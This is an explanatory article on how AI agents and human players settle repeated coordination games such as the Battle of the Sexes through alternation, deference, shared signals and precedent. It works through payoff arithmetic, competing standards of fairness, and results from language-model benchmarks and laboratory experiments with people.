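# How AI agents settle conflicts of preference: turn-taking, deference and precedent

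## Wanting to coordinate, but on different outcomes

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, mixed-motive coordination is a situation in which all sides lose if they fail to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of coordinating. For example, two colleagues need a weekly call, but one likes mornings and the other likes late afternoons. Each would rather take the call at the less convenient time than miss it, but neither wants to do so every week. People usually settle this with a short conversation. Some now leave it to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads a calendar, sends messages and books a slot. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for, so when two principals disagree, their agents do too.

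*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task. Five agents, each with a private calendar, had to schedule five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. The agents could chat before each participant submitted its own booking, and a meeting counted only if all three booked the same slot. Often an agent had to move an errand to make room, so the choice of slot also determined who bore the burden. The seven models tested scheduled between 77 and 93 per cent of their meetings, but they divided the burden unevenly. The researchers calculated how much more burden each agent bore than it would have under an optimal schedule, then measured how far that excess strayed from the group's average. When moving an errand counted for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its importance, the figure ranged from 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent that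 protects its user's privacy by not revealing how much of a burden a move would be can make the division less fair, because the others lack the information they need to share the burden evenly.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, in which an agent negotiates a meeting time for its user, found a related weakness. Current models usually booked the meeting but often accepted a worse time than they could have had. Two agents can form habits with each other, though, only if they meet repeatedly, and to study that, researchers mostly reduce the problem to a very small game.

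### The Battle of the Sexes and its relatives

The standard game is the Battle of the Sexes, sometimes called Bach or Stravinsky. It dates from 1957 and takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The table below uses the payoffs from the version in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), with the weekly call in place of the evening out. Agent A's principal prefers mornings, agent B's prefers afternoons, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

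| | B picks morning | B picks afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks morning** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks afternoon** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Suppose both pick the morning. B gets 7 and would prefer the 10 it would get if both picked the afternoon, but if B alone switches, it gets 0. A has no reason to switch either. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both picking the afternoon is another, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. Being considerate does not help much, because both agents get 0 if each picks the hour the other's principal prefers, just as they do if each holds out for its own principal's hour.

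In pure coordination games, the players also need to match but do not care on what, as when two friends must meet at one of two equally good restaurants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difficulty is that each player is tempted to defect. In Akata and colleagues' version, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with 0, so a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does. In the Battle of the Sexes, neither player can gain from a mismatch. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on cooperation between learning machines had mostly used games with a single outcome that everyone would recognise as cooperative. Games like the Battle of the Sexes have several such outcomes, and the players disagree about which to choose.

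In an anti-coordination game, agents must choose differently, one going and one waiting, and one role has a higher payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped telephone call. If both people ring back, they get the busy signal, and if both wait, they never talk. The one who rings pays for the call, so when they connect, waiting is worth 2 and ringing 1. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) uses a similar game called Battle of the Exes, in which two agents get nothing if they pick the same option and unequal rewards if they pick different ones. With two players, relabeling one player's options turns the telephone game into a Battle of the Sexes, so the arithmetic below applies to both. Relabeling no longer works when several agents want a resource that only one can use at a time.

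### Ways of settling it

A convention is a regular way of settling a recurring coordination problem that each side follows because it expects the others to. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, calls it behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still arguably the received view among philosophers, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis required that some other regularity could have done the same job, as when a country drives on the right but could have driven on the left. He also required the participants to have approximately the same preferences over outcomes, which fits the weekly call only loosely. A and B rank the two matches differently, but both prefer either match to any mismatch. Each gets 3 points more from its preferred match than from the other, but would lose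 7 or 10 by failing to meet.

The simplest convention is deference, in which the same side, or the side with a given role, always gives way. If A and B always choose the morning, B is deferring. The economist Robert Sugden describes a rule based on roles for disputes over an object, in which whoever already holds the object keeps it and the other backs off. Such a rule is harder on an agent the more often that agent ends up in the losing role.

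Turn-taking gives each agent its preferred outcome in a regular order. With two agents, this is called alternation. Turn-taking is slightly more complex than deference because the agents must remember whose turn it was last and start at the same point in the order.

The agents can also let a coin flip decide, as long as both see the result, choosing the morning on heads and the afternoon on tails. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each player acts on a signal from a common source, such as a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. Stastny and colleagues regard a fair coin that both sides observe as intuitively the most reasonable solution when their payoffs are symmetric, since it is efficient and gives both the same expected reward.

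Precedent means settling a case the way earlier cases were settled. It works by creating a focal point, an option that stands out, so that agents who cannot talk expect each other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they hadn't arranged a time or place, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. A slot that both sides used last week can stand out in the same way. According to Young, many conventions arise without any agreement, as such precedents accumulate.

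But the same precedent can lead to deference or to alternation, and it helps only once both agents see the same rule in it. If the first call took place in the morning, one agent may conclude that calls happen in the morning, and the other that it is now its turn to choose the time. They will then miss each other in week two. Sugden made this point against theories in which players simply learn from past play. He argued that a record of past choices can be extended in many ways, so the players must already share a sense of which pattern it shows.

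### What each arrangement pays

| Arrangement | Rounds matched | A per round | B per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always defers | 100% | 10 | 7 |
| Alternation | 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Shared fair coin | 100% | 8.5 on average | 8.5 on average |
| Separate randomising (equilibrium) | about 48% | about 4.1 | about 4.1 |
| Each insists on its own favourite | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the agents have no convention and no common signal, and each picks at random. For this to be an equilibrium, A's odds must make B's two choices earn the same on average. If A picks the morning with probability p, B earns an average of 7p from the morning and 10(1 − p) from the afternoon, and these are equal when p = 10/17. By the same reasoning, B picks the afternoon with probability 10/17. The two then meet in the morning with probability 10/17 × 7/17 = 70/289, and in the afternoon with the same probability.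 They match in 140/289 of rounds, a little under half, and each earns an average of 70/289 × (10 + 7), or about 4.1, per round.

This equilibrium treats both agents equally, but both would do better under the most lopsided convention in the table, where B gives way every week and still gets 7. The same is true whenever a player's favourite match is worth a, the other match b and a mismatch nothing, because separate randomising at equilibrium yields ab/(a + b), which is always less than b. If the agents instead flip independent fair coins, they match half the time and average 4.25 each, which is barely better.

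So even the side that always gives way does better than it would with no convention. But compared with alternation, B gets 1.5 points less per round and A gets 1.5 more. B cannot correct this alone, because it gets 0 in any round where it stops deferring and A does not change too. This loss from deviating alone can sustain an unfair convention just as it can a fair one.

Alternation and the shared coin have the same payoffs in the table, but their results can differ over a short run. Ten rounds of alternation give each side exactly 85 points. Ten tosses of a fair coin split five and five only about a quarter of the time, and roughly once in nine runs one side gets its way in eight rounds or more. A principal who looks back over a month of afternoon calls may care more about equal results than equal odds.

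### How a machine plays a repeated game

Alternation makes sense only in a repeated game, in which the same players play a single round, called the stage game, many times and can base each choice on what has happened so far. A strategy in such a game is a complete rule for responding to any history, such as "pick whichever hour we did not use last time". Akata and colleagues added up the points over ten rounds, counting each round equally. The next section discusses how stability changes when later rounds count for less. Researchers have tested two quite different kinds of machine on repeated games.

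Reinforcement learning begins with a program that chooses more or less at random. After each choice the program receives a number as its reward, and a learning rule makes choices that earned high rewards more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the program develops a habit that no programmer wrote into it. The habit can depend heavily on the partner. In the Battle of the Sexes trials in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), some learners faced opponents that had no reason to change their choice when they received no reward. The learners adapted to these opponents, which did not adapt in return, and the result was something close to deference.

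A language model is usually not trained during a game experiment. Akata and colleagues described the payoff table in a few sentences in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt listed the points for each combination of choices, said that there would be ten rounds with the same player, and ended with a request for a choice. The options were called J and F so that words like "ballet" would not influence the answer. Another model, or a copy of the same one (self-play), received the same rules from the other player's side. After both had answered, the researchers added the two choices and the points to each prompt and sent it back for the next round. The model itself did not change between rounds, so anything it picked up about its partner had to come from this growing record.

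Akata and colleagues set their models to give the most probable answer every time, which rules out deliberate randomising. If two identical copies answer this way and respond only to which option gives them more points, they will either both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's, so they will never match. They can match only if something else influences their choices, which may be as trivial as a leaning towards one letter or towards whichever option comes first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the same sequence of rules, history and question to test 25 models in 38 games. To guard against such leanings, Affonso varied the letters from trial to trial and shuffled the order of the options, and also left some randomness in the models' answers. In all such work, the points are words in a prompt, and nobody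 receives them. The experiments therefore show how a model handles an interest that someone has described to it, which is at least close to the position of an assistant told that its user likes mornings.

Akata and colleagues note that people who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often start taking turns. Only experiments can show whether AI agents settle on a convention, and which one, because the payoffs alone are consistent with several.

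It is easy to judge whether a convention is fair when the payoffs are symmetric, and much harder when they are not. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players can coordinate on an outcome that gives them 4 and 1, or on one that gives them 2 each. The first has the larger total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them satisfies a third principle, maximising the product of the two expected payoffs. Agents whose developers trained them separately on different principles may fail to coordinate at all, because each insists on an outcome it has good grounds to call fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

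An arrangement that suits both players can still leave other people worse off, and the two-player payoff table doesn't include them. In *CalBench*, the best slot for the three participants in a new meeting sometimes requires moving a meeting that outsiders had already agreed to. Similarly, two suppliers can coordinate successfully by taking turns winning a buyer's contracts, but the buyer then pays higher prices.

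## When turn-taking, deference and precedent are stable and fair

Suppose A and B alternate, holding their call in the morning one week and in the afternoon the next. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because each week's pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If B booked the afternoon in a morning week, it would get 0 instead of 7.

Alternation in the Battle of the Sexes does not need the kind of threat that sustains cooperation in much of the theory of repeated games, such as "if you cheat today, I will stop cooperating tomorrow". In *Breaking the Symmetry*, by the economist V. Bhaskar (1997), players ignore a deviation and follow the schedule the next week, and the player who deviated is still worse off for it.

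For the same reason, alternation remains stable when players know which round is last. A threat can't deter anyone in the final round, because there is no later round in which to carry it out. Players who foresee this have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. In the ten-round games that Akata and colleagues ran, the models knew when play would end, but two models that alternated would have had no reason to stop, even in round ten.

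Permanent deference is stable for the same reasons, since the side that gives way still loses by refusing. An arrangement that gives one side the mornings in two weeks out of three would also be stable, as would any other fixed sequence of matches. Stability therefore gives no reason to expect a fair convention rather than an unfair one. A proof that agents will reach some equilibrium, such as the convergence theorem for language models discussed in a later section, does not establish how they will split the points.

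### The advantage of going first

Alternation is slightly unequal if agents care more about earlier rounds than later ones. Economists describe this with a discount factor, the weight of the next round's points relative to this round's. With a factor of 0.9, next week's points count 0.9 times as much as this week's, and the following week's count 0.81 times as much. A factor of 0.9 also describes agents who value all weeks equally but expect a one in ten chance each week that the calls will stop.

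If A goes first, its payoffs run 10, 7, 10, 7 and so on. Every pair of weeks repeats the first pair, so A's weighted average over the whole run is the same as over the first two weeks, (10 + 0.9 × 7)/1.9, or about 8.58. B starts with the 7 and averages (7 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, or about 8.42. The gap is 0.16 points a week, compared with 3 under permanent deference.

*Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) gives the general formulas. If h is the payoff of a good turn, l that of a bad turn and δ the discount factor, the agent that goes first averages (h + δl)/(1 + δ) and the other averages (l + δh)/(1 + δ). The gap grows when agents are less patient. At a discount factor of 0.5, the averages are 9 and 8. The gap also grows when turns last longer. At a discount factor of 0.9, A and B average about 8.81 and 8.19 if they switch every four weeks instead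 of every week.

Patient agents can remove the gap by keeping a running total of what each has gained. Bhaskar describes a rule in which the agent with the lower total gets its favourite until it moves ahead, and then the other takes over. With a discount factor of 0.9, the order begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. The rule equalises the totals exactly for any discount factor above one half. At one half or below, the fairest schedule gives one agent the first good turn and the other every good turn after that. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, found that such schedules improve only modestly on simple alternation, and suggest that the schedules' complexity may explain why people rarely use them.

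These arguments assume that each side expects the other to stick to the schedule. If B thinks that A will give in after a few missed calls, B may gain by refusing. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.9 and B, who has always deferred, could win every future afternoon by holding out. B would gain by holding out through three missed calls, because 10 × 0.9³ is about 7.3, a little more than the 7 it gets by deferring, but not through four. Under alternation B has less to win, so it would gain by holding out through only one. A fair convention is therefore no more of an equilibrium than an unfair one, but it gives the agents less to gain by holding out.

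### Turns that need a threat

Turn-taking is more fragile when the side due to take the bad turn could do better by cheating. Lau and Mui use the example of two fishermen and two fishing spots. A fisherman alone at a spot gets its full value, and two at the same spot split it. If the good spot is worth 10 and the poor one 6, the fisherman due at the poor spot has no reason to cheat, because he would get only 5 by joining his neighbour. If the poor spot is worth only 2, he gains 3 by cheating, so turn-taking lasts only if cheating loses him enough later to outweigh that gain.

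Suppose that once either fisherman cheats, the turn-taking ends and both go to the good spot every day, earning 5 each. With a discount factor of δ, a fisherman about to take his bad turn values the next two days at 2 + 10δ if he keeps to the turns and 5 + 5δ if he cheats. He does better by keeping to the turns when δ is above 0.6. In general, the threshold is (t − l)/(h − t), where h is the payoff from the good turn, l is the payoff from the bad turn, and t is what each gets when both insist on the good option. For a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6 for the good turn, −1 for the bad turn and 2 when both insist, Lau and Mui calculate a threshold of 0.75, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would cheat.

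In the Battle of the Sexes, t is 0 and l is 7. Insisting out of turn loses points at once, so turn-taking is stable at any discount factor. Seeing two agents alternate in this game therefore tells us little about whether they would resist a real temptation to cheat. Suppliers who take turns winning a buyer's contracts are more like the fishermen, because the supplier due to lose could win today by undercutting.

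### How identical agents get started

So far A and B have had a schedule from the beginning. Two agents that have just met must work one out, and if they are identical and cannot talk, nothing distinguishes them. They may both insist or both give way every time, like two copies of a language model that always give their most probable answer, and so never coordinate. Some chance event has to make them act differently, and random choice is the simplest way to produce one.

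*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences can coordinate in repeated games. The players can choose at random until they match, then use the match as a precedent to stay coordinated. For the Battle of the Sexes, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa guessed in 1957 that "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation". Lau and Mui turned this guess into an exact strategy. Each agent picks an hour at random every week until the two match, then both switch hours every week. If one breaks the pattern, both go back to choosing at random.

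For this to be an equilibrium, each agent must insist on its own favourite with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between insisting and giving way. With payoffs of 10 and 7 and a discount factor of 0.9, Lau and Mui's formula gives a probability of about 0.525, compared with 10/17, or about 0.59, when the game lasts one round. Giving way first matters less when an agent gets its turn a week later, so both insist less often. Their chance of matching each week is almost half, so the first match takes about two attempts on average. Including the early misses, each agent can expect about 7.7 points a round, against 4.1 if they kept randomising separately forever.

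If the agent that wins the first match keeps its favourite hour permanently, winning is worth much more, and by the same reasoning each agent insists about 82 per cent of the time. The first match then takes 3.4 attempts on average, and each agent's expected payoff drops to about 6.9 a round. That is less than the 7 an agent would get by deferring from the first week to a partner who insisted, so competing for the better role uses up all the expected gain from winning it.

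In *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, Bhaskar (2000) calls a rule "bourgeois" if it repeats the first match forever and "egalitarian" if it evens out the payoffs. Identical agents cannot know in advance which of them will win the first match, so both should prefer the egalitarian rule, which gives them a higher payoff on average. Bhaskar concludes that if identical players must use identical strategies, efficient equilibria have to be egalitarian.

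The argument also deals with a difficulty in Haller and Crawford's theory. Players who do not care which option they match on can either repeat their first match or alternate. Either rule works if both players follow it, but a player who repeats will fail to match a partner who alternates. In a game of two rounds, the chance of matching in the second round is three in four if the players share a rule and one in four if they do not. A pure coordination game gives them no reason to prefer either rule. Bhaskar argues that even a slight conflict of interest favours alternating, because alternating then makes the first match more likely.

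I would be too quick, however, to conclude that agents will therefore alternate.

The argument holds only before the first match. Once a call has taken place in the morning, A does better if later calls are also in the morning, and so has a motive to read the precedent that way. The argument also has difficulty with patient agents. At discount factors above one half, infinitely many schedules equalise the totals exactly, so the advice to choose the fairest schedule no longer identifies a single one. Lau and Mui narrow the options by considering only turns of a fixed length, and find that switching every round is best for both agents.

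The same kind of random start can work in larger groups. *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) extends Bhaskar's approach to any number of agents that share several identical resources.

### Precedents, roles and shared signals

Lewis's theory of convention started from Schelling's work on pure coordination, as *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts. In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) concluded that reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a partner to follow precedent. They argued in part, as Sugden also did, that any record of past play fits many patterns.

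Goyal and Janssen also cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's argument that A and B each have a reason to follow the precedent only if the other will. Knowing that they both remember last week's call does not give either of them that reason. Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents need some convention already in place before experience can teach them another. A shared habit of treating whatever happened last time as the rule would be enough. But two agents with that habit will also preserve accidents, so if chance put their first call in the morning, B will defer from then on.

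Deference can also depend on a role. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled animals that compete for a resource and must choose whether to fight or retreat. Suppose a territory is worth 10 and losing a fight is worth −20, so two evenly matched animals that fight average −5 each. If owners always fight and intruders always retreat, an intruder that fights instead averages −5 rather than 0, and an owner that retreats gets 0 rather than 10. Biologists call this rule "bourgeois". *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) notes that Sugden extended the account to human property.

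Owners in this model are no stronger than intruders, and ownership works only as a cue. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, point out that under the same conditions the classical theory also allows the opposite rule, in which owners hand their property to any intruder, though this is rare in nature. When the same two agents keep meeting over the same object, the rule determines how fair the result is. If owners keep the object, the first owner has it for good and the other agent always defers. If owners hand it over at every meeting, the agents take turns.

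For the weekly call, the rule might let whoever proposes the call pick the hour. If A proposes four calls in five, A averages 9.4 points and B averages 7.6. The same rule applies to both agents, but it rewards the one that acts first more often, which may just be the faster program.

A shared signal can replace both the random start and the role. The coin in Aumann's correlated equilibrium need not be fair. Both agents would still follow a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, although A would average 9.7 and B 7.3. The date can serve as a readily available signal, with mornings in odd-numbered weeks and afternoons in even ones, provided that both agents have the same rule in mind.

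### Unequal stakes

With payoffs of 10 and 7 on both sides, every impartial standard of fairness leads to a fair coin toss, as Stastny and colleagues note. A standard is impartial if it makes no difference which player is which. Suppose instead that a morning call is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, an afternoon call is worth 4 to A and 5 to B, and a missed call is still worth nothing. Each match remains a Nash equilibrium, so any schedule of mornings and afternoons is stable, but three well-known standards of fairness lead to different schedules.

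| Standard | Share of mornings | A per round | B per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | all | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Largest product | one half | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Best for the worse-off side | one ninth | about 4.67 | about 4.67 | about 9.33 |

A morning call yields 12 points in total and an afternoon call 9, so maximising the sum means always choosing the morning. The other two standards depend on p, the share of calls held in the morning. A averages 4 + 6p points and B averages 5 − 3p. The product of these averages, 20 + 18p − 18p², is largest when p is one half, so the agents alternate or toss a fair coin. Helping the worse-off side means raising the lower average until the two are equal, which happens when p is one ninth.

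A fourth standard, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here it gives the same result as the product, since 7 is 70 per cent of 10 and 3.5 is 70 per cent of 5. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares all four as ways of choosing a correlated equilibrium for two agents that each want to finish their own route quickly.

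 The paper compares several because fairness, unlike efficiency, has no single agreed definition.

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Suppose B's principal had expressed the same preferences on a scale ten times as large, giving 20 to the morning and 50 to the afternoon. Holding every call in the afternoon now gives the largest sum, while holding every call in the morning is best for the worse-off side, which is now A. Both recommendations have changed even though the preferences are the same. Maximizing the product still gives an even split. Stastny and colleagues explain that theorists usually defend this indifference to scale by arguing that one person's utility can't be compared with another's, whereas adding up points assumes that it can. An agent that knows its partner's wishes only as numbers in a message can do little to check the scale, and a principal could gain by exaggerating.

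Standards of fairness exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which players can coordinate on payoffs of 15 and 10 or of 1 and 11. Both are equilibria, but any impartial standard would rule out 1 and 11, because the total is smaller and the worse-off player gets much less. The standards also agree in many games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models' choices in game-theoretic scenarios, considers the sum of the payoffs, their product and the worse-off player's payoff, and reports mainly the sum because the three largely agree in those scenarios. The standards seriously disagree only when the players' stakes differ, as they do in the example above.

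### Agents trained to different standards

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them to see what happens when agents bring different standards to the same game. One of their algorithms, a form of tit-for-tat, learns how two players would act to maximise a given standard, plays its own part, and punishes a partner that departs from the other part. Some of these agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality. A second algorithm, LOLA, takes into account how its partner will learn from its moves, and has no explicit standard.

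In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained apart usually cooperated. In a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and in a coin game with unequal gains, agents trained apart did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same standard, and much worse if they had different standards. LOLA agents had settled on different outcomes in different training runs of the Battle of the Sexes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

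In the unequal coin game, players could collect some coins only by stepping on them together and others alone. Always going for the joint coins gave the largest total but favoured one player, so an agent that disliked inequality would sometimes let the other player take a coin alone. On a scale from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result by either standard, two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that disliked inequality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard. In the low-scoring pairs, each agent probably claimed more than its partner's standard allowed, while in the high-scoring pairs each offered more than its partner asked. Stastny and colleagues observed that the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

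Their remedy is to make agents norm-adaptive. Such an agent has a list of several standards it accepts and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent draws again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the coin game, making one agent of the worst pair norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed. In the Battle of the Sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

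But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because it follows whatever standard an inflexible partner insists on. In the weekly call with unequal stakes, if B accepts all three standards in the table and A accepts only the largest sum, every call will be in the morning and B will get 2. Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this entirely, because beyond a certain point, a strategy that copes better with partners who hold rival standards is no longer in equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it. Each principal would therefore like to send an inflexible agent to meet a flexible one, but if both send inflexible agents with different standards, both lose. The principals thus face a mixed-motive coordination problem of their own when they decide which standards their agents may accept.

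The experiments also gave the agents information that real ones may lack. Each agent knew its partner's rewards exactly, whereas the scheduling agents in *CalBench* could keep the burden of a move private. The researchers wrote the list of standards by hand, and they suggest training agents to discuss which principles should decide between outcomes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that language-model agents negotiate by making commitments to each other based on shared values, but how to train agents to reason about norms in this way remains an open question.

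Pairing agents from different developers does not always make coordination worse. In the negotiation experiments of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs of language models did better than identical pairs when their goals conflicted most. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8 per cent of the best joint result, more than the stronger of the two achieved with a copy of itself. This is compatible with the failures that Stastny and colleagues found, because these agents could talk, and models from different companies may still have similar ideas of what is fair.

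## Experiments with people

In *Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018), 20 pairs at the California Institute of Technology played 40 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with the same partner. A player got 15 points when both chose that player's favourite, 9 when both chose the partner's favourite, and nothing when their choices differed. By the end, 40 per cent of the pairs were taking turns, 30 per cent had settled on one player's favourite, and 30 per cent were doing neither.

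Arifovic and Ledyard then hid each player's payoffs from the partner and also tried a version with unequal payoffs. In that version, the two matches were worth 20 and 9 to one player and 10 and 17 to the other, and each got 3 for a mismatch.

| Payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Alternated | Settled on one match | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | shown | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Unequal | shown | 40% | 55% | 5% |
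| Equal | hidden | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Unequal | hidden | 5% | 65% | 30% |

Each row covers only about 20 pairs, so a single pair moves a figure by about five percentage points. The split between the columns is also a little rough because it depends on only the last four rounds. A pair that switched every five rounds could count as having settled on one match, and something like this happened in 16 per cent of the games. Still, hiding the partner's payoffs made alternation rarer in both versions. The bottom row surprised the researchers, because players who could not see their partner's payoffs could not know that the payoffs were unequal. But they could see their own, and a player's favourite match was worth 7 or 11 points more than the other, compared with 6 in the equal version. That may have made them less willing to give it up every other round.

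Alternation typically began when one player switched back and forth from the first round and the other noticed and joined in. When players could see that the payoffs were equal, pairs that alternated needed about eight rounds on average to start doing so, and pairs that settled on one match needed five or six.

### Seeing the other player move

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) ran the best-known experiment on people in an anti-coordination game, reported in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. They used the Battle of the Exes, a game framed as a story about two former partners who both want the better of two coffee shops but will not enjoy their break if they meet. They recruited 284 pairs online and analysed 223, excluding those in which someone quit early or stopped paying attention.

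Each player steered a marker on a screen towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for others. If both players went to the same target, neither earned anything. In the simultaneous version, the players picked a target without seeing each other's choice, and the markers then moved there automatically. In the real-time version, the players watched each other move and could change direction at any moment. Pairs with the 2-cent target played 60 rounds, and pairs with the 4-cent target played 50.

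Hawkins and Goldstone measured efficiency, fairness and stability. Efficiency is a pair's total earnings as a share of the most it could have earned, which in this game equals the share of rounds without a clash. To calculate fairness, they counted the rounds in which each player got the better payoff and divided the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means an even split and 0 means that one player always won. They measured stability with surprisal, a measure from information theory of how hard it is to predict one round from the round before. Lower surprisal means a more stable pattern.

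| Version | Payoffs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 and 2 cents | about 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous | 1 and 4 cents | about 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Real time | 1 and 2 cents | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real time | 1 and 4 cents | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Players who could see each other clashed in about 16 per cent of rounds, against about 30 per cent for those who could not. Both groups did better than chance, since two players who each chose by tossing a coin would clash half the time.

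The fairness figures are weaker evidence. Two people choosing by coin toss would average a little over 0.7 on this measure over 50 rounds, because each would get the better payoff about equally often, so a mean of 0.69 doesn't show that people took turns. *The Coordination Gap* criticises research on the game in general because high scores for fairness or efficiency can arise purely by chance, and few studies report what random play would score. The scores also tended to cluster at two levels instead of around the mean, so the mean is a poor summary of them.

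Surprisal does depend on the order of events, and the size of the payoff gap had a large effect on it. Among pairs who could see each other, those with the larger gap had the most stable patterns in the experiment, and those with the smaller gap had the least stable. To find out why, Hawkins and Goldstone measured how long it took one player to turn away when both headed for the better target. With 4 cents on offer, players held out longer at first. About a fifth of the way through the game the difference disappeared, and from then on the pairs with more at stake had less conflict. Their early conflicts seem to have pushed them to agree on a rule. When the gap was only 1 cent, players could settle each round as it came, and many apparently never needed a rule.

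Some pairs settled on a stable pattern other than alternation. Because the better payoff switched at random between the top and bottom targets, one player could always go up and the other always down, and luck would even out their earnings. This version of the shared coin was more common among pairs who chose simultaneously. The surprisal measure gives credit for either pattern. Researchers have since used these human results as a benchmark for artificial agents, as in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*.

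Seeing the partner's approach therefore reliably prevents clashes, but whether it also produces a convention depends on how much the players stand to lose by arguing every time. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) offers a similar hint, although its players had no conflicting preferences. In the experiment, 40 pairs of students earned points by picking the same one of two colours. Many pairs developed a shared ranking of the colours, but pairs with more information took longer to form one.

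### Who gives way first

Turn-taking is harder to start in the game of two fishermen and two fishing spots, where a player loses something by giving way to a partner who insists. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, ran that game with 192 students in Hong Kong. Each student played seven matches, each with a new partner. After every round the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the match ended, with a one-in-ten chance that it did.

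In the low-conflict version, the good spot was worth 98 to a player alone there and 49 each to two who shared it, and the bad spot was worth 42. In the high-conflict version, the figures were 120, 60 and 20. Turn-taking earned each player an average of 70 a round in both. The die implied a discount factor of 0.9, so turn-taking was stable in theory in both versions: the formula in the previous section requires a factor above 1/7 in the first and 2/3 in the second. But in matches of more than four rounds, only 40 per cent of low-conflict pairs and 19 per cent of high-conflict pairs took turns. The rest mostly shared the good spot. Pairs that started taking turns almost never stopped.

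A wider payoff gap made turn-taking rarer in the fishing game, but it made conventions more stable in the real-time Battle of the Exes. The difference is probably due to what players gain or lose by conceding. A coffee drinker who concedes to a determined rival earns 1 cent instead of nothing, while a fisherman who does so loses 7 points in the low-conflict version and 40 in the high-conflict one.

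One player has to take that loss first. In the most common successful pattern, one player took the bad spot in the first round and the other took it in the second. Cason and colleagues call the first player a teacher. Teachers earned only 3 or 4 points a round less than partners who learned, but 12 to 15 points a round less than partners who never responded. One teacher kept alternating for 11 rounds while the partner went on taking the good spot. In the low-conflict version, teaching had to work only 4 per cent of the time to be worthwhile, and it worked 48 per cent of the time. In the high-conflict version, it had to work 51 per cent of the time but worked only 32 per cent, so on average those teachers would have earned more by insisting on the good spot.

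Experience had a larger effect than the payoffs. When neither player had taken turns in an earlier match, 20 per cent of low-conflict pairs and 7 per cent of high-conflict pairs took turns. When both players had, every pair took turns in both versions of the game. Selection must explain part of this, since students inclined to take turns were also the most likely to have done so before. But experienced players did behave differently, usually becoming the teacher when they met a novice. When two experienced players met, both gave way in the opening round about one time in six.

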